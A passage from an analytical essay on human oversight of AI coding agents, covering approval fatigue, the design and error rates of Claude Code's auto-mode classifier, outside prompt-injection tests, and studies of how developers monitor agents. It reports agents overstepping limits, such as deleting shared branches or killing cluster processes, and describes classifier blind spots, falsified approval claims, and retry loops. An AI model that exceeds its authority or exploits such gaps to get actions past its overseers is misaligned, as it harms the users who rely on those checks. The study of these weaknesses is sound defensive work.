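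The form of the request may matter too. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) reports that most approval requests in real products show a raw command on a single line, while more informative displays, such as a preview of the changes to a file, are used for other kinds of approval. Programmers can judge many raw commands, but not all. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), which examines 290 reports of agents harming files, gives the example of `python3 setup.py`, which looks routine but, like `./cleanup.sh`, does not show what it will do. Anthropic describes its commands as clearly dangerous, though, so this problem should matter less here than in ordinary use, provided the testers could read shell commands well. Their skill is a little uncertain, because Anthropic calls them "professional testers" in its text and "paid developers" in its chart.

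The testers also had less to lose than a developer who approves the deletion of a real database, because they were working on nothing of their own in an environment built for the study. Some may have reasoned, correctly, that nothing there was worth protecting. On the other hand, people who know they are being evaluated often take more care than usual. The experiment does not show which effect was larger, so the 13.6% is a poor estimate of how often developers refuse dangerous commands on their own machines, although only a very large correction would bring it near 89%.

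### How people approve on their own projects

Anthropic's usage data come from real work but are less useful than the experiment. Users approve 97% of permission requests in Claude Code (the March post gave 93%). Anthropic takes such a high rate as a sign that many users click reflexively, but concedes that most requests are probably for safe, routine commands. If 97% of requests are harmless, a perfectly attentive user will approve 97% of them. An approval rate can show inattention only when someone knows how many requests deserved refusal, and that was known in the experiment.

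When Claude presents a plan, by contrast, users reject it 39% of the time, so they evidently read some of what the agent shows them. But people reject plans for many reasons other than danger. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) asked 203 developers who use coding agents why they intervene. The most common reason, given by 65%, was that the agent had misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction. Only 34% mentioned a risky or destructive command. So a user may well reject plans that misread the task and still overlook a dangerous step in one that gets it right, which is close to Macedo's worry about plausible-looking plans.

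Many dangerous commands never produce a request at all, because the user has switched requests off in advance. According to Anthropic:

- 49.5% of active users of the terminal version had written their own rule allowing some shell commands, as of June 2026.
- 5% allowed any shell command, and another 43% allowed an interpreter such as Python, which comes to much the same thing because a Python program can delete a folder as easily as `rm` can. (The wording leaves it unclear whether these are shares of all active users or only of those with a rule.)
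- 62% had either used `bypassPermissions` mode or chosen "don't ask again" for a shell command.
- 25% of interactive sessions started in `bypassPermissions` mode.

In an Anthropic study of usage, new users already approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, and more experienced users gave the agent more freedom, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*.

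Reports of damaged files suggest that automatic approval is the more common way for human approval to fail. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, problems with user review contributed to 105 of the 290 cases. In 80 of these, actions were approved automatically, and in 31 the request told the user too little, with a few cases having both problems. These reports cannot show how often such failures happen, because people do not report the times when no files were damaged. Still, experiments on how well people read approval requests cover only users who have left the requests on.

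### The flagged sessions

Anthropic also compared the two arrangements in real use. It took sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety pipeline had flagged for review, all from accounts that had opted in to having their data used. A model graded the severity of harm in each session from 0 to 10, where overwriting a scratch file scored 0, deleting rows from a production database scored 7, and leaking a company's entire source code scored 10. The model also graded, from 0 to 10, how explicitly the user had asked for the action, so that a deletion the user had ordered would not count against the agent.

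Among flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a harmful action of severity 7 or above that the user had not explicitly asked for. In auto mode the figure was 2.4%. The gap held at every severity level Anthropic tested.

These are percentages of flagged sessions, not of all sessions, so they could differ widely even if the two modes were equally safe. Suppose each mode had 10,000 sessions, 20 of which did serious harm, and the pipeline flagged all 20 in both. If it flagged 317 manual sessions and 833 auto mode sessions in total, the shares would be 6.3% and 2.4%. Auto mode is meant for longer stretches of work, which may well give the pipeline more minor things to flag. Anthropic publishes neither the number of flagged sessions nor the share of all sessions that it flagged, so nobody outside the company can rule out this explanation.

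The users also chose their own mode. In March, Anthropic had told them that auto mode was no replacement for careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure, and it gave much the same advice in August. Users who followed this advice would have used manual approval for production databases, where an accident of severity 7 is most likely. Sessions under manual approval could then look worse because they contained more dangerous work. It is also unclear how often a person approved the harmful action in those sessions. Claude Code ignores rules that allow a whole interpreter in auto mode but applies them under manual approval, so some of the damage may have come from commands that no one had to approve. The comparison is consistent with the experiment but would not persuade many people on its own.

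### Independent evidence

Anthropic published these findings in the announcement that made auto mode the default on several of its plans. The company chose the commands or the vendor who handled them, built the classifier, and sells the product, which is a good reason for someone else to repeat the test. No outside group seems to have done so.

The next day, in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) fully accepted that constant approval requests do not produce safe behaviour. But he noted that the classifier still missed 11% of the commands, and he asked for more independent confirmation, mainly of Anthropic's separate claims about resisting instructions hidden in web pages and files. He prefers to run agents without access to data or tools that could do harm.

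The survey by Wu and colleagues is the best available answer to the objection that Anthropic's testers had nothing at stake, because it asks developers about their normal work. Of the 203 respondents, 64% said they often approve at least one of seven types of action without close review. The share was 61% among those who closely read most or all of the code their agents write and 67% among the rest, a gap that could easily be chance. Knowing about the danger evidently doesn't make people read the requests, since the share was higher among developers who knew of security incidents or worrying practices involving agents than among those who did not (70% against 43%). That difference remained after the researchers adjusted for how much each person used agents.

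The same survey also suggests that the experiment was somewhat extreme. For any single type of action, at most 36% of respondents said they often approve without close review, so most believe they usually look before letting an agent run a destructive command. They may overestimate how often they look, and the survey did not test whether those who looked would have spotted a problem. The respondents were also volunteers, not a representative sample. Those who inspect diffs, the line-by-line displays of changes to a file, less often approved destructive commands or requests to read secrets without close review.

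*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) is the closest thing to an independent experiment, though it is not a replication. In the study, 113 people from outside the software industry each supervised a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and shopping. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for. People who had to approve every action blocked an average of 59.6% of these seven.

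That is more than four times the refusal rate of Anthropic's testers, but the task was very different. Participants saw only 18 requests, all in plain language, and more than a third deserved a refusal, so they had reason to stay alert. Refusals also varied widely by action. Of the 34 people in this group, 27 refused to let the assistant post publicly that they were travelling and 22 refused the permanent deletion of an old timesheet, but only four objected to an unrequested call to the airport. How often people catch bad actions depends on what they can see in the request and on how often something is wrong.

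In a second group, a model let eight harmless actions through and sent the other ten to the user, including all seven that went too far. These participants blocked 53.9%, slightly less than the first group, even though they had far fewer requests to answer. This casts some doubt on the hope that people will judge requests better when they get fewer of them. The comparison does not test a classifier like auto mode's, because Yan's model never blocked anything itself.

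A third group first wrote general rules on spending, sending, deleting and reading private information. They mostly chose "ask me" (114 of 140 rules), then approved two-thirds of the excessive actions they were asked about. Participants in all three groups reported a high degree of control, so people's sense of control is a poor guide to how much they have.

### Requests from sub-agents

Anthropic gives no separate figures for sub-agents in the experiment, the usage data or the flagged sessions. There is some reason to expect people to do worse with sub-agents, although this is extrapolation. Twenty busy sub-agents could produce four requests a minute, which would take a user past 50 requests in under 13 minutes. Beyond that point, Anthropic's testers refused only 5%. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 58% of developers found it very or extremely demanding to track changes across files,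 sessions or agents. A test with sub-agents would need to use the same swapped request, labelled with a sub-agent's name.

### Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi: oversight that wears out the overseer

Anthropic responds to weak human approval by handing most of the decisions to a classifier. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) start from the same weakness in their position paper, *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, but conclude that developers should redesign the work so that people can do it. The paper cites Anthropic's March post on approval fatigue, not the August experiment.

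Mitchell and her co-authors argue that "oversight degrades the overseer". In their account, someone who uses an agent has to pursue their own goal and supervise the agent at the same time. The agent produces plans, tool calls and results faster than anyone can follow, and the interface presents them in the way that suits the agent. Under that load, people fall back on quick judgments. They also get less practice at the underlying work, so over months they lose the skill and the awareness of the situation that they would need to catch a mistake. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this in 1983 as an irony of automation: the more a machine does, the less prepared its operator is to step in when it fails.

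The authors also worry about training. Developers often treat a user's approval as a sign that the agent did well. If tired users approve whatever sounds confident, training on their approvals may teach agents to produce confident, easily skimmed summaries, which make the next user even less careful. The authors present this loop as a possibility and don't show that it has happened.

The evidence for short-term inattention is fairly good, and the drop from 17% to 5% would have strengthened it. The evidence for lasting loss of skill is weaker. Mitchell and colleagues rely mostly on other kinds of work, such as doctors performing colonoscopies with AI assistance and people writing essays with a chatbot, plus some self-reports from developers. Anthropic's experiment followed each tester for only one session, so it can't distinguish lasting loss of skill from inattention that would pass by the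 next day.

The authors propose measures of six kinds, some for the companies that build agents and some for the organisations that use them. The ones that bear most directly on approval requests are these:

- Friction at important moments. The software might make users record their own view before they see the agent's recommendation, or ask what assumption their approval rests on.
- Fewer and larger decisions. The agent finishes a unit of work and presents it as one set of changes to review.
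- Limits on the reviewer's workload, through breaks, rotation between tasks and shifts.
- Separation of roles, so that the person who approves an action is not the one who gains from its going ahead.
- Planted errors, known as canaries, which show whether a reviewer is still catching mistakes.

Anthropic's figures suggest that rest alone is not nearly enough, since people whose early-session performance was fully restored by a break would still approve 83% of dangerous commands. Reviewing finished work in batches has the same weakness as `acceptEdits` mode, because it comes too late to stop `rm -r old-renders`. Friction looks more promising for the few irreversible actions, although Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge early evidence that people dislike systems designed to curb their reliance on AI. Users who already switch off ordinary approval requests would presumably switch off slower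 ones too, unless an employer prevented them.

They also answer three objections. The first is that people will adapt, as they did to search engines. The reply is that a search engine returns something to evaluate, whereas an agent asks for authority to act. The second is that better explanations will solve the problem. The reply is that tired people don't read explanations properly and may trust the agent more merely because it offers one. This seems right, but the finding about developers who inspect diffs partly supports the objection, since it may be easier to pay attention when there is something concrete to look at. The third is that better-aligned AI will make oversight unnecessary. The reply is that this relies on advances nobody has yet demonstrated, and that laws and safety frameworks require oversight now.

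They do not discuss Anthropic's alternative, in which a second model makes most of the decisions. Anthropic did not test theirs either. It compared its classifier with the ordinary one-line request, not with a request that came after a break, explained the command's likely effects in plain language, or required the tester to type a reason. Anthropic wrote in March that auto mode is "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully approves every action. The experiment cannot identify such people, because a single refusal might be due to skill or luck.

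Anthropic's swapped command was in effect a canary, a dangerous request planted to see whether the reviewer refuses it, and each of the 1,053 testers saw it once. A company could plant several canaries among its own developers' requests over a month, with the same safeguard that approving one runs nothing, and learn which developers reliably refuse them. Mitchell and colleagues warn that this is a form of workplace surveillance, that managers might use it to judge performance, and that people may learn to pass the test without getting better at the job.

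## Claude Code auto mode: a classifier approves and the user supervises

Planted requests can show whether a reviewer is paying attention, but the reviewer still has to decide on every request. Anthropic's auto mode leaves most of these decisions to the classifier that did much better than the testers. Anthropic launched it on 24 March 2026 as a research preview for the Team plan (Anthropic, *Auto mode for Claude Code*, 2026; Willison, *Auto mode for Claude Code*, 2026). On 14 August it became the default for new Claude Code sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans, and in October Anthropic announced the same change for most of its other Claude apps on those plans. Enterprise and API customers at first had to opt in, but Anthropic has since made it the default on every plan.

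### Three routes for a tool call

Most tool calls never reach the classifier. Anthropic published the design on 25 March, and it sorts calls into three tiers:

- Calls allowed by a rule run at once. A built-in list covers tools that cannot change anything, such as those for reading and searching files, and users can add narrow rules of their own, for example for `npm test`.
- File edits inside the project also run at once.
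- Everything else goes to the classifier, including shell commands, web requests, file changes outside the project and the start of a sub-agent.

According to Anthropic's documentation, auto mode ignores not only rules that allow a whole interpreter but also rules that let sub-agents start without review.

Anthropic exempts project edits because the user can review them through version control. As with `acceptEdits` mode, version control does not help with files the user never committed. Edits to certain protected files, such as Claude Code's own settings, now require review.

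Another gap resembles the one in Deep Agents. In Code Mode, the model writes a program that makes several tool calls. The classifier reviews the program once, before it runs, but doesn't review the calls it makes as it runs.

### Why the classifier does not get the agent's explanations

The classifier has to judge whether the user would have authorised an action, a narrower question than whether the action helps with the task. Anthropic tuned it mainly to catch agents that go further than the user wanted or misunderstand how much an action will affect. In one incident at the company, a user asked Claude to "clean up old branches", and it deleted branches on the shared server, although the user may have meant only local copies.

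For each decision, the classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, except simple lookups such as file reads. It now also receives the project's standing instructions. Claude Code removes the agent's own explanations because an agent that has reasoned its way to a bad action could persuade the classifier to approve it with a false claim, such as "the user implicitly approved this earlier."

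Claude Code also removes the results of tool calls from what the classifier reads, since hostile instructions usually arrive in web pages and files. A separate check scans those results before the main agent reads them and adds a warning if they look like an attempt to take over the agent. An attack therefore has to get past that check and mislead the agent into proposing an action that the classifier accepts.

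Anthropic also tried giving the classifier other combinations of inputs. Adding the agent's explanations and the tool results made it worse at catching overreach. With only the tool calls, it caught the most overreach but also blocked actions that users had plainly requested.

The drawback is that the classifier often cannot trace a detail to its source. In the disk-space example, it would receive the command `rm -r old-renders` without the listing that led to it, so it could not check that the folder takes up 80 gigabytes or that nobody has opened it for a year.

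Scripts cause a similar problem. The classifier can read the text of `./cleanup.sh` if the agent wrote it during the session, because the text is in a tool call, but it may have only the script's name if the file was already in the project.

### Two stages and their error rates

The classifier works in two stages. A fast filter answers yes or no without reasoning and has instructions to block when in doubt. If it lets a call through, the call runs. If it flags the call, the same model looks at the same material again, reasons step by step and makes the final decision. Anthropic reported these error rates in March:

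| | Harmless calls blocked (10,000 real calls by staff) | Overreaching actions missed (52 real cases) | Data leaks missed (1,000 synthetic cases) |
| - | - | - | - |
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The reasoning stage can only release calls that the filter has flagged, so it lowers false positives but cannot lower false negatives and may raise them. Out of 10,000 harmless calls, the filter alone would block 850, and both stages together would block 40. At that rate, a session with 250 harmless calls would have one blocked on average, which is tolerable because the agent usually finds another way to do the job.

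In exchange, the share of missed overreaching actions rises from 6.6% to 17%. That is about nine of the 52 cases, compared with three or four for the filter alone. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%. The sample also leaves out overreach that nobody noticed, because it comes from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it later. Anthropic also tuned the filter on this set, so the 6.6% is probably too low.

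In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had consented. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a pull request) has not asked for a force-push, which overwrites the code's shared history. As with an approved delegation, the classifier has to determine what the user's approval covers.

Anthropic has since tightened what counts as consent. To clear a blocked force-push, the user must name both the branch and the action. Permission normally covers one action. For some actions, such as sending code or secrets outside the organisation, the user's permission is not supposed to be enough, and the user has to leave auto mode or run the command personally.

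The March figures are for a classifier that ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6. By late November the default was Sonnet 5, so the current error rates may be quite different. The classifier missed 11% in the August experiment, but this does not establish an improvement because the commands were different.

### What outside testers found

Anthropic arranged two outside tests before it changed the default. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, spent two weeks inserting artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions. Anthropic strengthened the classifier in response, and Apollo tested it again, partly on attacks that Anthropic had no access to. On the attacks Anthropic had no access to, the new version caught about half of what the old one had missed, but missed about 2% of what the old one had caught. Across all the attacks, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. Apollo built the attacks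 to find weaknesses, so the 7% figure does not estimate the miss rate in ordinary work.

Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to test 72 scenarios in which attackers used hidden instructions to try to make the agent harm its user. Each scenario was run ten times per model, and none of the 720 attempts worked against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in auto mode. This is weak evidence about auto mode itself, since the same models resisted nearly every attack without it. With approvals switched off, their average failure rate was 0.09%, which would be about two successful attacks in 2,160 attempts across the three models. The attackers had also optimised their attacks against an older model, Opus 4.7.

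A perfect score on 72 scenarios does not guarantee the same result on new ones. *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* describes a late August demonstration in which the researcher Johann Rehberger's attacks on Opus 5 in auto mode worked in three or four runs out of five. He cautioned that these samples were too small to give a general success rate.

Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) report the least favourable results in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, the first independent evaluation of auto mode, published in April. They wrote 128 requests for server and infrastructure work in which the goal was clear but the target, the reach or the risk was not. They then compared 253 changes the agent tried to make with what the user had authorised. Auto mode let through 81% of the changes that exceeded that authorisation.

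File edits inside the project made up 36.8% of all changes, and the classifier never reviewed them. When the agent lacked the usual command-line tool, it often got the same effect by editing a file that recorded the system's state. This workaround was most common in clean-up tasks, where auto mode missed 92.9% of the excessive changes.

The file-edit gap explains only part of the result. Among the 160 changes that the classifier did review, it missed 70.3% of the excessive ones. It blocked the other 29.7%, but it also blocked 31.9% of the legitimate changes, so on these tasks its decisions were no better than chance. Ji and colleagues attribute the difference from Anthropic's 17% to a very different workload, not to an error by Anthropic. That is fair, because they deliberately chose ambiguous requests. But people often make similar requests, such as "free some space".

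*Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, October 2026) compared auto mode with other automatic approvers on two sets of tasks. On 682 tasks with various dangers, 14.8% ended in harm under auto mode, against 19.7% when the agent ran without approval. On 102 tasks in which the harm was hidden inside a tool that the user had asked the agent to run, 62.7% ended in harm under auto mode and 71.6% without approval. In one of these tasks, the user asked for a database migration, and the project's migration command also deleted three tables. Auto mode allowed the command because it was exactly what the user had requested.

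These percentages are weak evidence of how well auto mode works as Anthropic ships it. The agent and the classifier both ran on other companies' models, each task ran only once, and the runs without approval ran the agent inside a different program. The difference of nine tasks in the hidden-harm set could also be due to chance.

The same paper tested a remedy in a better-controlled comparison. The researchers' system, Caper, runs each command in a disposable copy of the workspace, reports the changes to a model, and undoes the command if the model rejects them. When Caper replaced auto mode's classifier and everything else stayed the same, harm in the hidden-harm tasks fell from 62.7% to 6.9%. Caper would help a great deal with `./cleanup.sh`, but less with `rm -r old-renders`, whose effect is already clear from the command. In that case, the approver doesn't know that the folder holds the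 only copy of some films.

### How a delegated task comes to look authorised

Sub-agents make it harder to judge whether the user consented to an action. A sub-agent's record starts with the main agent's instruction, where the user's message would normally be, so a classifier reviewing the sub-agent's calls treats that instruction as the user's request. If the main agent has misunderstood the user or exceeded the request, the sub-agent will still appear to be doing what the user asked.

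Claude Code runs three checks to deal with this:

1. Before a sub-agent starts, the classifier compares the task description with the main conversation, where it can still tell the user's words from the agent's. It can refuse the delegation.
2. While the sub-agent works, its calls follow the same three routes as the main agent's, under what Anthropic describes as the main conversation's block and allow rules.
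3. When the sub-agent finishes, the classifier reviews what it did and its final report. If something looks wrong, Claude Code puts a security warning at the top of the report but still delivers it.

The check on return is for tasks that start out harmless but go wrong partway through, for instance because of hostile instructions on a web page. Anthropic does not explain why it keeps a suspicious report. One likely reason is that the main agent needs a record of what happened, especially if the sub-agent has already changed something.

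The main agent can also send new instructions to a sub-agent that is already running. Since version 2.1.222, the classifier has reviewed those messages too. Without this review, the main agent could delegate a harmless task and change it later.

In the disk-space example, the outcome depends on how the main agent words the task. The table shows the outcomes that Anthropic's published rules suggest for two wordings. Nobody has published a test of this case.

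| Task description | Check on the delegation | Check on `rm -r old-renders` |
| - | - | - |
| "Find large folders that are no longer needed and remove them" | May pass, because the user asked for space and the task names no folder | Should probably block, because the deletion is permanent and the task does not name the folder |
| "Delete `old-renders`. The user has approved this." | Should block, because no message from the user approves it | May pass, because the instruction looks like the user's own approval |

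With the vague description, the check on the command matters most. The false claim of approval in the specific description is easy to detect at delegation but hard to detect afterwards, so both checks are needed to cover the two cases.

Even the "probably" in the table is uncertain, because two of the classifier's rules cover the deletion of the films. By default, it blocks the irreversible destruction of files that existed before the session, but it also permits local file operations in the working directory. Which rule prevails depends on a model's judgment, which might vary from one run to the next.

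Suppose the user had told the main agent, "Don't delete any finished films." The classifier treats such a statement as a reason to block, even if its default rules would allow the action. It could apply the statement when it reviews the delegation, but presumably not inside the sub-agent, unless the main agent passed the warning on. The statement can also disappear when Claude Code shortens a long conversation to save space. Anthropic recommends a deny rule to anyone who needs a guarantee.

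If the deletion goes through, the review on return comes too late to protect the films. Its warning might lead the main agent to tell the user while a backup or a recovery tool could still help. Or the main agent might read the warning and carry on.

### When a person comes back in

When the classifier blocks an action, the agent gets the reason and tries something else. Claude Code notifies the user and keeps a list of recently blocked actions, from which the user can approve a retry. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in one session, auto mode pauses and Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval. Auto mode resumes when the user approves the action Claude Code asks about. Users cannot change either limit.

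If `disk-cleaner` proposed deleting `old-renders`, then `raw-footage`, then `archive-2023`, and the classifier blocked all three, the user would get a request and could explain what the folders are for. Mistaken refusals alone should seldom trigger the rule, since at a rate of 0.4%, it would take about 5,000 harmless calls to produce 20 of them. But they may cluster, because Anthropic attributes repeated blocks mostly to missing information about the user's systems.

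The three-in-a-row rule has a weakness because each new attempt gives the agent another chance to get a dangerous action past the classifier. If each attempt had a 17% chance of succeeding, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in three would be 1 − 0.83³, or about 43%. Real attempts are not independent, since a classifier that has refused one deletion will probably refuse a similar one. Still, the rule counts only refusals, and one dangerous action that the classifier misses resets the count.

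In a non-interactive run there is usually nobody to ask. Under the March design, Claude Code ended such a run when it reached either limit. According to Anthropic's current documentation, it blocks the action but lets the agent keep working. A long overnight job therefore doesn't fail because of a few mistaken refusals, but the agent also has no limit on attempts. On the same rough assumption, ten tries would give an 84% chance of at least one success.

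Two other defaults are stricter. Since version 2.1.302, non-interactive runs start in Manual mode unless someone chooses another mode, and Claude Code then refuses any action that would need approval. In auto mode, Claude Code blocks an action if Anthropic's server fails to return a verdict on it.

### Whether this is on the loop

In auto mode a model approves actions, so no human is in the loop. The user is on the loop only if they follow the session and can press the stop key. That excludes someone who starts a task and goes to bed, a use for which Anthropic partly promotes auto mode. In its launch announcement, Anthropic wrote that with ordinary approvals "you can't kick off a large task and walk away". One of its customers, the self-driving company Nuro, runs research agents overnight and reviews the finished changes in the morning. Such review after the fact may be quite adequate for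 code that nobody has yet put into use. Auto mode also encourages Claude to keep going without asking clarifying questions, which gives users fewer chances to notice a misunderstanding.

Macedo's definition, which includes alerts and exceptions, fits better because auto mode produces alerts and passes some exceptions to the user. But nearly all of these concern actions that the classifier has already stopped. When the classifier wrongly allows a deletion, the user gets no alert and has to spot the command among many harmless ones.

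The classifier has one advantage over a person on the loop because it acts before the command runs. In one long session at Anthropic, Claude tried to kill processes across about 2,000 containers on a computing cluster and queued deletions that would have destroyed training jobs on hundreds of chips. Auto mode stopped the commands before they ran, but a person watching the screen might well have been too late.

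Anthropic still recommends that users review Claude's actions themselves for high-stakes changes to production infrastructure. This advice is slightly at odds with Anthropic's own experiment with testers. It makes more sense if users review a few important commands instead of hundreds of routine ones, though Yan's results cast some doubt on that too.

The user also has to know beforehand that the stakes are high. An engineer about to change a live database knows this, but someone who asks for more disk space probably does not and would leave auto mode on. For commands that a user can name in advance, an ask rule requires a person's approval while the rest of the session stays in auto mode.

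## What people notice when they monitor agents

An ask rule covers only the commands the user anticipated. The user can at most monitor everything else that auto mode lets through. Monitoring prevents harm only if a person has time to notice the problem and stop it before the harm is done. After that, it helps only if someone can still undo the action.

### How long the user has

Let h be the time from the first visible sign of a harmful action until the damage is complete. The user needs time n to notice the sign, d to decide that something is wrong, and s to make the agent stop. If n + d + s is longer than h, the user is too late. If it is shorter and the damage builds up steadily, the user prevents a fraction 1 − (n + d + s)/h of the damage.

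In the earlier example, an agent spends an hour rewriting the wrong program. If its user checks the screen every ten minutes, they see the mistake after five minutes on average. If they take one more minute to decide and stop the agent, they prevent 90% of the wasted work. With `rm -r old-renders`, h is about two seconds, so the same user finds out about five minutes too late on average. Even someone who never looks away would have to read the command, remember what is in the folder and reach the stop key within those two seconds.

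Many worrying shell commands are this quick, including ones that overwrite a file, push code to a server or send data. An approval gate removes the deadline, but Anthropic's test suggests that many people don't use the extra time to read the command.

Undoing an action also has a deadline. If an agent deletes a folder of films and each night's backup overwrites the last one, the user has until tonight's backup to notice. If the agent had moved the folder to a trash folder that keeps files for 30 days, the user would have 30 days. A user who supervises on the loop would gain more from that change than from a better display of running commands, although the disk would stay full until the trash folder deleted the files. A user can change a leaked password, but some actions have no remedy, such as sending an email that someone has since read.

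An agent often gives some warning, so the user may have longer than two seconds, but only if they are looking at the right sub-agent. `disk-cleaner` lists the folders first and may remark that `old-renders` looks unused, in which case h starts with the remark. The next tool call may still follow within seconds. Someone who rotates through 20 sub-agents, spending 15 seconds on each, returns to each one every five minutes, so they have only a 5% chance of looking at the right one when the deletion starts.

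### Errors that people miss in a finished run

A user who has plenty of time still has to recognise an agent's mistakes. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, tested how well people do this in three studies of 12 participants each. The participants all worked for a large technology company and already knew something about agents. They used Magentic-UI, an agent that browses the web, runs code and handles files inside a container, and asks for approval before irreversible actions.

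In the first study, participants ran three tasks at the same time and could step in whenever they liked. Leaving out attempts that ran out of time or hit technical faults, person and agent together got 16 of 31 wrong:

- One of nine attempts to put a pizza in an online shopping cart.
- Five of ten attempts to collect all the tuna appetizers from a recipe site.
- Ten of twelve attempts to work out what a family would save with annual passes to an aquarium.

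In six of the aquarium attempts, the agent could not find the price for a child and estimated it. Only three of the six users noticed. The agent also assumed that the family lived outside Washington state, which affects the price, and only two participants noticed. Magentic-UI had prompted one of them, and the other "happened to be watching the task at the right time". In the failed pizza order, the agent's log listed three items in the cart when there were two. The participant read the log and believed it, so reading it more closely would not have helped.

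Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues did not have anyone run the same tasks one at a time, so it is unknown how many of these errors came from dividing attention among three tasks.

The second study removed that distraction. Participants reviewed finished runs one at a time and judged whether the agent's answer was correct. The researchers prepared three kinds of summary by hand, and the agent's full record was also available.

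| Summary | Wrong answers caught | Correct answers accepted | Average time |
| - | - | - | - |
| Flowchart of the agent's steps | 39% | 92% | 6.5 minutes |
| Short text linked to screenshots | 52% | 83% | 6.5 minutes |
| List of requirements and assumptions | 65% | 100% | 8.7 minutes |

Each summary came with different tasks, which may explain some of the gap. The participants' explanations are more informative. When they accepted a wrong answer, they often wrote that the agent's process looked reasonable. The process in the disk-space example also looks reasonable, even though it destroys the films.

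In the third study, the researchers built the list of requirements and assumptions into the full record and compared this display with Magentic-UI's ordinary one. Twelve new participants each judged eight finished runs, half of them wrong. They were right 77% of the time with the new display and 73% with the old one. The published averages imply that people missed 11 of the 24 wrong answers with either display, and that the small gain came entirely from rejecting two fewer correct ones. When people accepted a wrong answer, they were more confident with the new display, averaging 4.8 on a seven-point scale against 3.6 with the old. They found errors somewhat faster with the new display (230 seconds against 271), though with so few people this could be chance.

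These participants knew they were looking for errors, could use the web freely and had about five minutes for each run, yet they missed 46% of the wrong answers. Several said they would make less effort in everyday use. A wrong ticket price is probably harder to spot than an `rm` command, though, so the figure does not apply directly to dangerous commands. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues present their work as relevant to multi-agent systems but did not test whether errors are harder to find when several agents share a task.

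### What developers do while an agent works

Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, asked 17 developers how they supervise coding agents at work. The interviews took place in July and August 2025 and lasted about an hour each. Twelve participants worked at the same company as the researchers, and nearly all used agents several times a week.

The developers described four kinds of work: setting limits before a task, planning it with the agent, watching the agent as it runs, and reviewing the result. They rarely watched, and most never made a point of looking at the agent's reasoning. When they noticed trouble during a run, it was usually because the run was taking longer than normal or the conversation had gone on for too many turns. Those cues can reveal an agent that is stuck or has lost track of its task, but not a deletion that takes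 two seconds.

Stepping in was also less useful than the phrase "on the loop" suggests. One developer found that giving an agent the right information partway through did not get it back on track, so the developer would stop it, rewrite the instructions and start again.

The developers talked most about reviewing finished work, where they relied on four shortcuts. They treated the agent's plan as an accurate account of what it had done, took passing tests as proof that the code was correct, skimmed outputs and summaries for anything odd, and trusted the agent in areas they did not know well. Dhanorkar and colleagues consider these shortcuts necessary because nobody could review all the work. This is reasonable enough for code, since a developer can usually fix a bug later. None of the four would have saved the films. The plan was to remove unused folders, no software test covers a folder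 of films, and a summary that reports 80 gigabytes freed looks like success. One participant had a better safeguard against this kind of harm, a list of things the agent must never delete.

The interviews contain almost nothing about supervising several agents at once. One developer gave two agents the same prompt and felt more confident when their answers agreed. Comparing answers helps only if the agents make different mistakes. For example, two agents that both see an unopened 80-gigabyte folder may well make the same mistake and agree to delete it.

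Dhanorkar and colleagues suggest that people seldom watched their agents because the tasks were small and finished quickly. But people may not watch more closely when agents work for longer. In *The Work Behind Delegation* (Park, Arvi and colleagues, 2026), 19 experienced developers thought aloud while working with their usual agents on a task of their own for about 40 minutes, then drew a diagram of how they supervise. Some left an agent alone when it could keep going without input. The researchers call this activity "Wait", and the participants who did it insisted that it was separate from monitoring.

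While an agent worked, some people instructed or supervised another one. Others did unrelated work, and one mentioned watching YouTube. Another described reading the agent's output for a bit, doing something else, then coming back and stopping the agent if something seemed really off. They knew a researcher was observing them, which if anything would have made them watch the agent more than usual.

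Park and colleagues then studied 102 Reddit threads from May to August 2026, with 12,912 comments. In 30 of them, they marked 1,114 passages about supervision. Only 73 of these passages concerned monitoring, compared with 366 about reviewing finished work and 204 about planning. How often people write about an activity is a rough guide to how often they do it, and the researchers had picked threads with a lot of discussion of supervision. Still, the low share for monitoring is consistent with the interviews.

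The threads also show how running several agents changes monitoring. Some developers wrote that a thorough plan let them stop monitoring one agent and use the time to manage others. The attention a good plan saves may therefore go into running more agents, not into watching each one more closely. Other developers handed the monitoring to agents. One had agents watch for others that were "hung or stuck in place". Another built a relay that passes messages between Claude and Codex, freezes when anything strange happens, and then alerts the developer. Because the relay freezes first, the developer can read the alert an hour later without the delay making things worse.

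Another commenter preferred hooks to written instructions because a hook "fires every time whether the model thinks it's relevant or not". That is true only if the product also runs the hook for sub-agents, and several products did not. Park and colleagues documented what developers do but did not measure how many mistakes any of these arrangements caught.

### Hedwig: adjusting how often the agent asks

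If people will not watch an agent constantly, it might learn when to interrupt them. *Hedwig* (Shukla, Feng and Wang, 2026) began with a survey of 21 software engineers, nearly all with at least eight years of experience. The engineers' most common worry, shared by 13, was subtle bugs that pass review. Eleven wanted the agent to check in at key milestones, and two wanted it to check in only when something risky or unexpected came up.

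The researchers then built Hedwig, a coding agent that adjusts its requests to the developer's past decisions. Firm rules come first, such as a ban on changing a particular folder. For everything else, a statistical model scores the proposed action using 13 features, including the size of the change, how sensitive it is and how often the developer has approved or refused similar ones. In the researchers' demonstration, the score led to one of three outcomes:

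- Above 0.90, the action goes ahead without notice.
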